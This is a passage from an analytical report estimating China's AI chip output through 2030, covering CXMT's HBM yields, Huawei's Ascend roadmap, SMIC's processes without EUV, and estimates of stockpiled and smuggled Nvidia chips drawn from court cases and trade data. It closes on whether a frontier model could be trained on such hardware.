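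If CXMT also raised its poor yield from 25 to 70 per cent, it would get nearly three times as much memory from the same wafers, without a new factory. Epoch's figure for 2028 already assumes some improvement. Reuters reports that CXMT has sent customers a second version of its HBM3E with changes meant to raise yields. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* puts mass production as early as 2027.

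CXMT also has a commercial reason to move into HBM slowly. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was more than seven times that of a year earlier, and it took 9 per cent of global revenue from DRAM, the ordinary computer memory whose dies also go into HBM stacks (Chen (2026), in *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*). Every wafer that CXMT moves to HBM is one it cannot sell as ordinary memory in a booming market, and at present most of the HBM from that wafer would be scrap. Chinese chip designers need HBM badly enough to pay for it anyway. Some buy foreign HBM through unofficial channels at several times the normal price, and Huawei and three other designers raised their chip prices by 20 to 50 per cent in September.

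### Huawei's faster roadmap

In September 2026, Huawei moved up the launch dates of its next AI chips. It now plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) reports that the 960DT will arrive three quarters earlier than previously planned and the 960PR one quarter earlier.

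| Chip | Due | 8-bit speed compared with H100 | Memory | Bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 2025 | About 0.8 | 128 GB | 3.2 |
| 950PR | Early 2026 | 0.5 | 128 GB | 1.6 |
| 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.5 | 96 or 144 GB | 4 |
| 960DT | Early 2027 | 1.0 | 288 GB | 9.6 |

The 910C cannot do 8-bit arithmetic directly, so its figure is a comparison of 16-bit speeds. The 960DT's speed comes from *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026), and its memory figures come from *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (ServerNews, 2026). Huawei plans to double speed again with the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029.

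The new dates narrow the expected gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips in 2027. Epoch expected Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's that year, but it was comparing Nvidia's Rubin with the 950. Rubin is about nine times as fast as the 960DT. Huawei is still years behind. The 960DT will match the H100's speed more than four years after the H100 began shipping, and Epoch doesn't expect an Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, until the 970 at the end of 2028.

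The earlier launch does much less for total output. A 960DT needs three times as much HBM as the 96 GB version of the 950DT but does only twice the arithmetic. As long as memory is the limit, switching to the 960DT would cut the compute Huawei gets from its HBM by a third, unless it sells a version with less memory. Customers could still prefer the 960DT because they would need half as many chips for the same compute, and so less wiring between them. Huawei has admitted that supply cannot keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

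The 960PR may matter more for the total. Epoch's figure of 1 million H100e for 2028 covers only chips with Chinese HBM, because Epoch found no sign in Huawei's published plans of further chips with slower memory. Huawei has since split the 960 into DT and PR versions, as it did with the 950. If the 960PR also uses no HBM and is as fast as the 960DT, making 750,000 a year would add about 0.75 million H100e.

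### Making processors without EUV machines

Export controls deny SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it prints its finest patterns with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. DUV light has a longer wavelength and cannot print lines as fine as EUV can in one exposure. SMIC therefore builds up a single layer from several exposures, each slightly offset from the last. Every extra exposure takes time, adds cost and risks misalignment.

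This method has taken SMIC to processes the industry classes as 5 to 7 nanometres (names for generations of technology, no longer measurements of anything on the chip). Epoch expects SMIC to stay in that range until the end of the decade, because Chinese-made EUV machines probably won't be ready until after 2030. SMIC's next process should fit 137 million transistors per square millimetre, about 20 per cent more than its current one. TSMC plans to move to a 1.6-nanometre process by 2028, so it would keep its lead of about two to one in transistor density.

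With so little help from smaller transistors, Huawei has to double its chips' speed mainly by using more silicon. It can make each die larger or put more dies in a package, and a large die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies shrinks exponentially with area:

yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip measures 137 square millimetres. If 70 per cent of those dies work, as Epoch supposes for illustration, D is 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The same factory would then get 35 per cent good dies at 400 square millimetres, 18 per cent at 665 and 12 per cent at 800.

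These percentages help explain why Huawei's roadmap replaces the 910C with a slower chip, the 950. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), that the loss of speed could mean that SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips at all, and that most 910C processors came from TSMC. Epoch thinks Huawei deliberately chose smaller dies to improve yield. The formula is consistent with both explanations. A 910C uses two dies of 665 square millimetres each, and a 950 uses two of 400. Including the area lost to bad dies, SMIC would use about 7,500 square millimetres of wafer for each 910C and 2,300 for each 950. It would get more than twice as much compute from each wafer by making the 950.

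Designers can often save a faulty die by switching off the damaged part, so real yields are probably better. Even without this, SMIC has enough wafers for now. One wafer would supply about 30 Ascend 950s, so a million would take about 33,000 wafers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, conservatively puts SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At the 2026 rate, a million 950s would use little more than two weeks of SMIC's output, which supports the report's conclusion that processors are no longer Huawei's bottleneck.

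### LogicFolding

Huawei plans to get past the density limit with LogicFolding, which splits a processor across two layers of silicon bonded one on top of the other. This fits nearly twice as many transistors over the same area of circuit board without shrinking them. Some signals also travel a short distance between layers instead of a long way across the die, so the chip can run faster or use less power.

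Huawei is trying this first on phone chips. For its 2026 Kirin, it reports 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre than in the previous model. It also reports 41 per cent lower power use and a 13 per cent higher top speed, but not both at once, because the power saving comes from running the chip at a lower speed and voltage.

An AI processor is much harder to fold than a phone chip. It gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps 10, and some of that heat has to escape through the other layer. Larger dies are also more likely to have defects, and if Huawei bonds whole wafers together, a stack works only when both of its dies do. At the defect rate used above, about half of Kirin-sized stacks would work, but only 1 or 2 per cent of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei could avoid much of that loss by stacking only dies that have passed testing, or by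 folding smaller dies.

China is better placed here than in lithography. Its packaging companies have decades of experience, the memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers in this way, and China can still import most of the machines. But Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in its Ascend chips until the Ascend 990 in 2030. Nvidia will reportedly stack its own processors in 2028, using TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process. Nvidia's chips would then have over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, nearly four times as many as that year's Ascend chips. LogicFolding could matter a good deal in the 2030s, but it can add very little to China's output before then.

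### Why other forecasts differ

| Forecast for 2026 | Makers covered | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Huawei | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| McGuire, median case | Huawei | 1 million | 650,000 |
| McGuire, high case | Huawei | 2 million | 1.3 million |
| Patel and colleagues, made in 2025 | Huawei | 250,000 to 300,000 | 200,000 to 240,000 |

Only Epoch published a total in H100e. The other rows apply its conversion rates to each forecast's chip counts.

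Epoch works out how many chips the available memory allows, while McGuire takes the high end of public estimates for 2025, assumes growth from there, and doubles everything for the high case. Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2027 in his median case and 4 million in his high case, all of them 950s. That would be equivalent to 1 million or 2 million H100s, and somewhat more now that the 960DT will be available for most of the year. Neither case includes a limit on memory supply, so the high one looks doubtful. Even in the high case, Huawei's output in 2027 would be only about 2 per cent of Nvidia's.

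McGuire also notes that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100 in practice, not the 80 per cent that its rated speed suggests. Using the 60 per cent figure would lower Epoch's 2026 total by about 80,000 H100e.

The low forecast from Patel and colleagues depends on excluding slower memory, which they considered unsuitable for leading models. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, which is close to Epoch's estimate after adjusting for the smaller size of those stacks. They concluded that Huawei could not make even 1 million chips that year without more foreign HBM. Huawei then used slower memory in half of its chips. The forecast may prove right about Chinese HBM but far too low on the number of chips, which is a good reason to treat any limit based on HBM alone with caution.

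IFP's estimate for Chinese output in 2026 is also low, at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents. An Nvidia B300 does about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the range is roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100e. This falls between the 120,000 H100e that Chinese HBM supports for Huawei in Epoch's model and the 500,000 that all Chinese-made memory supports. The estimates probably differ because they include different amounts of stockpiled HBM and slower memory. The low end of IFP's range is hard to reconcile with its October figures for China's total stock of compute, which allow for about 1.1 million H100e of new Chinese-made chips during the year.

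DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecasts that all Chinese makers together will ship 2.12 million chips in 2026, 136 per cent more than in 2025. It puts their share of the world market at about 13 per cent, several times Epoch's percentage for Huawei alone. Much of the difference comes from counting chips instead of compute.

Patel and colleagues were pessimistic about Chinese HBM in 2026, but they are also the most optimistic about how much China could make. They thought it could easily produce tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers. CXMT's total capacity is about 300,000 wafers a month. At the 12 stacks per wafer that Epoch's results imply, half of that capacity would produce some 22 million stacks a year, enough for 950DTs totalling about 2.8 million H100e. The disagreement is therefore about how many wafers CXMT switches to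 HBM. Epoch's inputs put the share at 9 per cent in 2026 and 20 per cent in 2028. In 2025, CXMT lacked the equipment to convert its ordinary memory lines, but Patel and colleagues thought it would eventually get that equipment unless the United States and its allies tightened their controls.

### Chinese makers other than Huawei

Subtracting Epoch's 1.5 million Huawei chips from the DIGITIMES total leaves about 600,000 for other companies. The main ones are Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon, all of which DIGITIMES places far behind Huawei. Epoch puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI compute production at 80 per cent, so the others would make about 220,000 H100e in 2026, or a little over a third of an H100 per chip.

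These companies face the same shortages as Huawei and have less power to get around them. Cambricon's chips are popular with Chinese technology companies, especially ByteDance, but its latest sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). CXMT has sent HBM3E samples to several chip designers, so Huawei will have to share whatever CXMT makes. Growth at Cambricon or T-Head would mostly change who gets the memory. It would raise China's total output only if their chips did more computing per gigabyte of memory or did not need HBM.

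In Epoch's model, the other makers get 35 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2028. If they used it as efficiently as Huawei does, they would produce about 0.5 million H100e. Adding Huawei's 1 million and the possible 0.75 million from 960PRs would bring China's total that year to about 2.2 million H100e, still about 2 per cent of Nvidia's output.

### The optimistic case for 2030

Epoch also made a rough estimate of what Huawei could produce in 2030 if almost everything went well. The estimate assumes that Chinese companies can process 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and devote 30 per cent of them to HBM. That would be 600,000 HBM wafers a month, about 18 times the rate at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, with four times the speed of an H100 and 384 GB of memory. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e, or 3 to 4.5 million chips.

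This is more than ten times the figure for 2028, and two assumptions account for nearly all of the increase. One is that China starts five or six times as many HBM wafers. Some forecasts put China's total memory capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month in 2030. At that capacity, the result would fall to between 8 and 13 million H100e. CXMT alone might reach 300,000 HBM wafers a month, half the optimistic figure.

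The other assumption is that Huawei gets three times as much compute from each gigabyte of memory, because the hypothetical 980 is four times as fast as a 960DT but has only a third more memory. If its memory grew as much as its speed, the total would fall to between 4 and 6 million H100e. Nvidia is already considering less memory for each unit of compute, so Huawei could plausibly do the same, but the chips would be less suitable for work that needs a lot of bandwidth.

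By then, processors might be scarce again. A 980 would be eight times as fast as a 950. If speed rises in line with the number of transistors, each 980 would need about 5,300 square millimetres of silicon on SMIC's next process. At the 35 per cent yield calculated above for 400-square-millimetre dies, one wafer would supply four or five chips. Making 3 to 4.5 million a year would take 55,000 to 80,000 wafers a month. The higher figure is all the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have in 2027. Doubling the yield would halve the number of wafers needed, and Huawei is building its own factories. But in this scenario, a surge in China's HBM output would be wasted unless Chinese processor output grew with it.

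Even 18 million H100e in 2030 would be only about 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. But that single year's production would be ten times the entire outside pool of early 2026.

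## How much do stockpiled parts and smuggled chips add?

Smuggled chips, together with Huawei chips built from stockpiled foreign memory, made up more than half of the outside pool at the start of 2026. The stockpiled memory will run out this year, after supplying roughly another 220,000 H100e of Huawei chips. Smuggled chips totaled about 660,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and will probably reach 1.0 to 1.3 million by the end of 2026, but nobody can measure them well, and the true figure could easily lie outside that range.

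### What is left of the stockpiles

Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before new US controls on it took effect. Most of it was an older Samsung type with 16 GB per stack. Epoch AI works out what remains by subtracting what Huawei has already used.

It assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of the stacks, or 10.4 million. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 of its 910B chips, with four stacks each, and 610,000 of its 910Cs, with eight. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks. If one chip in five fails during packaging, Huawei used up 7.6 million stacks to make them, which leaves 2.8 million:

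2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 280,000 more 910Cs.

This remainder is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers. If Huawei got 70 per cent of the stacks instead of 80, it would have enough left for only about 150,000 chips, compared with 410,000 at 90 per cent.

The forecast for 2026 is 430,000 chips, up from 280,000 in the original calculation, because Huawei also obtained smuggled memory in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that this memory went into that year's 910Cs, which left enough of the stockpile to make another 150,000. The 430,000 chips provide about 340,000 H100e, including about 220,000 from the original 280,000. Huawei should use the last of the old stacks during 2026. Any left after that would be little help, since they are too small and too slow for the newer 950DT.

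Huawei also stockpiled processor dies. Front companies ordered an estimated 2.9 million of them from TSMC on its behalf, in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI estimates that the wafers cost roughly $500 million. A 910B uses one of these dies and a 910C uses two. Allowing again for packaging failures, Huawei's output in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 1.9 million dies, and the remaining million would make 400,000 more 910Cs. That is close to the number that the memory allows, but the match is partly luck, because SMIC made some of the earlier processors and some of TSMC's dies may be faulty. Running out of dies would also matter less than running out of memory, because SMIC can make more dies.

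None of this adds to the 904,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count, which already includes Huawei's output through 2025. But the 910Bs and 910Cs in Epoch's calculation come to about 570,000 H100e, so most of the compute that analysts call Chinese-made came from chips with foreign memory.

### Could smuggled memory replace the stockpile?

Estimates of smuggled HBM are even weaker than estimates of smuggled chips. The main evidence is sudden jumps in the monthly revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory. Epoch AI treats all revenue above their normal level as illicit sales, converts it to memory at $15 per GB, and assumes that Huawei gets 80 per cent of that memory. It calls the result highly speculative. For 2026, the method gives enough memory for 80,000 Ascend 950DTs, or 40,000 H100e, worth about $115 million at that price.

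Epoch AI considered an extreme case for 2028 in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese plants supply to it. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100e to roughly 11 million, still about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch thinks is implausibly large.

For a supplier trying to impose safeguards, though, the absolute amount matters more than the comparison with Nvidia, and 11 million H100e in one year would be three times the outside pool of late 2026. So the test's $40 billion price is more reassuring than its 11 per cent figure.

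A smaller flow would be easier to achieve and would still matter. If Huawei smuggled only as much HBM as Chinese plants supplied to it in 2028, it would double its output from HBM-based chips, adding about 1 million H100e. At the same $15 price, that memory would cost around $4 billion, some 35 times the value of the memory in the 2026 estimate, and the black-market price is probably well above that. But US prosecutors already allege that one scheme diverted $2.5 billion of finished servers, so smuggling on this scale is possible.

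### Estimating smuggled chips from both ends

Every smuggled chip has to leave legal trade somewhere and reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI therefore estimated the quantity of smuggled chips in two ways, one using reports of chips going missing and the other using reports of chips on sale in China.

The diversion estimate begins with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of the cases account for nine-tenths of that computing power.

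| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| All others | 17,000 | 20,000 |

The Supermicro case is the stronger of the two large ones. Prosecutors allege that people at this American server maker sent $2.5 billion of Nvidia-based servers to an intermediary that passed them on to China. The indictment's only definite figure for arrivals in China is $510 million, for April and May 2025. It also says that most of the intermediary's servers went there, and that the intermediary lacked the capacity to store or use so many. Grunewald points out that the reported buyer was in Bangkok, and that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in a country with only a few hundred. Epoch's model counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion.

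The Megaspeed figure is the 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's audit. Nvidia now says it has found nearly all of them, but Grunewald reports that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited did not have Megaspeed's servers. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of these chips went to China.

Police and journalists miss some smuggling, so Epoch AI divides the discounted total by a detection rate. Its median guess for that rate is 25 per cent, with a range from 10 to 80. Epoch bases the guess on detection rates of about 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It argues that detection should be higher for chips than for drugs, because catching a repeat offender also exposes their earlier shipments.

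The estimate depends heavily on that guess. The diversion method gives a median of about 530,000 H100e. At a 25 per cent detection rate, this implies that roughly 130,000 of the alleged 282,000 H100e reached China. The table shows both starting points.

| Detection rate | Total if 130,000 H100e of the alleged chips arrived | Total if all 282,000 arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
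| 25% | 520,000 | 1.1 million |
| 80% | 160,000 | 350,000 |

Lowering the assumed detection rate from 80 to 10 per cent multiplies the estimate by eight. Analogies with tax evasion do little to narrow this range, because they don't show how well anyone monitors the server trade. A later report suggests that investigators had missed a lot. Grunewald cites a news story, based on two people who know a Megaspeed executive, that $7.5 billion of shipments took about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That would be more chips than are on Epoch's whole list, though some may be the same chips Megaspeed bought.

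For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. Epoch uses 38 to 150 sellers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. Sales per seller are much harder to pin down, and the range runs from 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Taking the geometric middle of both ranges for 2024 gives

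75 sellers × 1,600 chips ≈ 120,000 chips.

The simulated total is higher, at 169,000 chips, largely because a few very big sellers raise the average. The model also adds chips that users import without a dealer, estimated at about 18 per cent of the total.

The resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Averaging the resale and diversion simulations, with more weight on diversion, gives the published figure of 660,000 and a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined range is narrower than either method's own range, which is justified only if the two methods make independent errors. But they share some evidence. Several brokers appear in both lists, and some of the servers that reporters saw on sale in 2025 may have come from the alleged Supermicro scheme.

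The median is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute at the time, roughly as much as the US developer xAI had.

### Why the published estimates are close together

Two earlier estimates fall within Epoch's range, including one by Grunewald and Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
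| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates share data, so their closeness is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and estimated only 2025. Epoch also took its 2024 seller counts and sales volumes from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged a typical seller's volume, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

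About half of the gap between ChinaTalk's and Epoch's estimates comes from the number of chips, and the other half comes from their type. Epoch assumes that smugglers moved quickly to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which make up about half of its 2025 total and count as about 2.5 H100s each. Epoch's mix looks more realistic, because the Supermicro indictment mentions B200s, a Blackwell model, from April 2025, and the *Financial Times* found that they were the most widely available model on the Chinese black market that summer.

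A single court case can change these figures substantially. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after the Supermicro charges became public.

### What trade records show about 2026

Customs statistics provide a check that does not depend on informants or prosecutors. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $18,000 per H100e, the price of the alleged Supermicro shipments, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of Epoch's total for the same two years.

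The gap for 2026 is larger. Nanos and colleagues put it at $11 billion or more, and find that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. If all $11 billion were spent on AI servers at the same price, it would buy about 620,000 H100e.

A mismatch between Chinese and Taiwanese trade records can arise from legal trade. China records imports by where the goods were made, and Taiwan records exports by where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears as an import from Taiwan in China's data and an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which China can buy freely.

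Nanos and colleagues infer from prices that many of the servers contain AI chips. Servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, and the average jumped in 2026. Eight Nvidia B300s alone cost around $320,000, and ordinary servers are far cheaper, so this is a good inference. But price does not distinguish smuggled servers from licensed ones. China has legally bought about 40,000 H200s, which would be worth more than $1 billion at $31,000 each, and some of them may be in the total.

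Trade records are also incomplete. Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source of smuggled chips is re-export from the United States, which Asian trade figures may not capture. The records also cannot show who uses a server after it arrives, or whether it works.

If between half and all of the $11 billion was spent on smuggled AI servers, those servers would add 0.3 to 0.6 million H100e. Adding Epoch's 660,000 gives a total of 1.0 to 1.3 million by the end of 2026. IFP's projection of about 1.0 million is at the bottom of this range.

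Records of individual shipments cover only a tiny part of such a flow. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. Chinese universities and research institutes bought another 56 restricted chips, for $1.7 million, in the six months to January 2026. Together, these would be less than 1 per cent of the value in the Supermicro case. Kondi counted only chips named in documents and says the findings almost certainly understate the total.

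Seizures are similarly small. Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers worth S$16.7 million in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). They intercepted another shipment, worth US$12.2 million, in October, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Together, the shipments were worth roughly US$25 million, about 1/440 of the Taiwanese discrepancy. Such cases prove that the trade exists and continues, but they are almost useless for estimating its size.

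### Converting 1.5 gigawatts into chips

SemiAnalysis has the highest recent estimate, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China, first published in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026). The estimate excludes the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and it comes from a private model of where every AI chip goes. According to Nanos and colleagues, the firm has consistently seen more chips leave the factories than data centres outside China report installing. The gap could also include chips in warehouses or unreported data centres, so the missing chips can't all be assumed to be in China.

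The earlier conversion to 1.1 million H100e counted every chip as an H100. The total is higher if some are B200s, which are assumed in the table to need 2.0 kilowatts each, compared with 1.4 for an H100.

| Mix of chips | Kilowatts per chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| All H100s | 1.4 | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| Half H100s, half B200s | 1.7 | 0.9 million | 1.5 million |
| All B200s | 2.0 | 0.75 million | 1.9 million |

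The Supermicro case gives some support to these power figures. If 80,000 chips need more than 100 megawatts, each needs more than 1.25 kilowatts. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts the same 1.5 gigawatts into as many as 1.5 million chips, which allows only 1 kilowatt each. A B200 can use that much without the rest of the server, so 1.5 million is probably too high.

A total of 1.1 million H100e agrees well with the trade data and with IFP. But the middle row is closer to the mix that Epoch found for 2025, and it would raise the outside pool at the end of 2026 from about 3.5 million to 4.0 million H100e. The range of 1.0 to 1.3 million smuggled H100e still seems a better central estimate, because others can check the data behind it, though SemiAnalysis's figure is a good reason to think the range is more likely too low than too high.

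### How long will the smuggled chips last?

Smuggled chips come without a warranty. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them, and that it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. ChinaTalk's count of China's compute does not subtract chips that have burnt out. Owners can keep some servers running with parts from broken ones, but each such repair leaves them with fewer servers.

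No one has published a failure rate for these machines. If 5 per cent failed each year and were not replaced, a fleet of 1.2 million H100e would still have about 1.0 million after three years. At 10 per cent it would have about 0.9 million. Epoch AI estimates that nearly three-quarters of the computing power smuggled through 2025 arrived in that year, so most of the chips are fairly new. The fleet's share of the world's compute will shrink much faster from growth elsewhere than from breakdowns. Another year of growth like 2026 would halve the smuggled chips' share even if they all kept working.

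Scattered ownership may be a bigger obstacle to frontier training than wear. In 2024 many Chinese sellers had only dozens of chips to sell each month, and one told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A developer would need about 80 orders of that size to collect 20,000 chips, and would probably get a mix of chip models.

Larger deals have since become common enough to change this picture. Epoch AI lists two brokers who handled 2,400 and 4,800 H100s. A single reseller reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in the spring and summer of 2025, which would be around 10,000 chips at the prices of the time. Developers also do not have to buy the hardware themselves. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the documents.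 If they are accurate, at least one leading Chinese developer can already rent smuggled chips through a service that no US-aligned supplier can cut off.

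## Can a frontier model be trained on this hardware, and how much would it take?

By the end of 2026, several Chinese developers had trained large models entirely on Chinese chips. The largest well-documented run took about 10^25 arithmetic operations. A frontier run probably takes at least 50 times as many, which would require about 145,000 Nvidia H100s running for 100 days at good efficiency, or 290,000 at half that efficiency. Developers also need chips for experiments and users' requests, so they need two to four times as many in total as the training run uses.

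### What training needs besides arithmetic

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the first and most demanding stage, a developer feeds the model trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Thousands of chips each process part of a batch of tokens, calculate how the parameters should change, and combine their results. The next step can't begin until every chip has finished, so one slow chip delays all the others.

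Chips can spend more time exchanging results than doing arithmetic. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute measured this when it gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a finished model with 1.6 trillion parameters, further training on Huawei's Ascend 910C. According to its report, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), communication took 52 per cent of the chips' working time under publicly available settings. Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into useful training, was under 12 per cent. The institute's engineers raised utilisation to 34 per cent on the same hardware by dividing the work differently and rewriting the slowest code.

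Some of the lost time comes from how developers fit a large model into memory. One common method works like an assembly line, in which each group of chips holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. The last group has nothing to do at the start of a step, and the first has nothing to do in the middle. With p groups and m portions of data, the idle share of each step is

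(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1),

so four groups and eight portions waste 3/11 of the time, or 27 per cent. China Telecom avoided this when it trained its Xing 4 models on Ascend chips, as *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes. It spread every layer over many chips, which collect the pieces they need just before using them. On a test cluster of 1,024 chips, this cut each step from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds. The method depends on very fast links, because the chips have to fetch the pieces again for every layer.

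Small delays also reduce throughput more as a cluster grows. China Telecom found that ordinary background tasks on the host computers were delaying some chips. Moving those tasks to separate processors raised throughput by 1 to 2 per cent on 512 chips and by 5 to 10 per cent on 8,192.

Training needs less memory bandwidth than serving users does, but it can still be short of it. In the Shenzhen tests, the part of a 910C that loads numbers for ordinary matrix multiplication was busy 96 per cent of the time, while the part that multiplies them was busy about half the time. Huawei's 950PR has half the 910C's bandwidth, so it is a poor chip for training.

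Developers increasingly train with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, and ChinaTalk notes that halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed of a chip built for the shorter format. The 910C can't get this speedup, so its rating of 0.8 H100e, which is based on 16-bit speeds, falls to about 0.4 when the H100 runs in 8-bit.

Finally, the cluster has to keep working for weeks or months. With tens of thousands of chips, parts fail often, and an undetected arithmetic error can damage the model without stopping the run. Developers save copies of the model so they can go back to an earlier one, but each time they do, they lose the training done since that copy was saved.

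### Comparing 72 chips with 8,192

Nvidia and Huawei both use their fastest links to connect a limited group of chips, called a scale-up domain. Engineers try to keep the heaviest communication inside this group. Huawei's domains contain far more chips than Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI. The table's last column multiplies the number of chips by each chip's speed.

| System | Chips | Link speed per chip (terabytes a second) | Total arithmetic (H100e) |
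|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72, with B300 chips | 72 | 0.9 | 180 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384, with 910C chips | 384 | 0.4 | 310 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 950 chips | 8,192 | 1.0 | 4,100 |

The SuperPoD has 114 times as many chips as the Nvidia rack but only about 23 times the computing power. The link speeds also measure different things. In the Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can send data at full speed at once, to any chips in the rack. The CloudMatrix 384 can do this too, at a lower speed, using optical cables between its 16 racks.

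Huawei can't build a network like that for 8,192 chips, so it joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024, and eight pods through another layer of switches. A chip can send 1.0 terabyte a second into this network, but data going to a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested. Huawei has not published the speed between the two halves of the system, which would show how bad the congestion gets. Nvidia's network also has a bottleneck, since speed drops about ninefold, to 0.1 terabytes a second per chip, once data leaves the rack.

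The CloudMatrix figures also count against ChinaTalk's view that a country with mostly weak chips could not train a frontier model. The system's links carry about 0.5 terabytes a second per H100e of arithmetic, versus 0.36 in the Nvidia rack, and they connect five times as many chips. However, connecting more chips takes more switches and optical parts, which add to power use and make failures more frequent than in a single rack.

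Large domains suit the mixture-of-experts models that developers now build. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. A developer can spread the experts over hundreds of chips, so each chip stores less and mostly sends very short messages. In the Shenzhen profile, this traffic between experts took less than 8 per cent of the chips' time. Combining results across copies and slices of the model took 25 per cent, and passing data from one stage of the model to the next took 19 per cent.

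### CANN and CUDA

Developers rarely program chips directly. They use a framework such as PyTorch, which relies on lower-level software to run each operation, manage memory and move data between chips. On Nvidia hardware, that software is part of CUDA, which researchers have been improving since before the current AI boom. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, was first released in 2018 and comes with a communication library called HCCL. Huawei also has its own framework, MindSpore, which China Telecom used for Xing 4.

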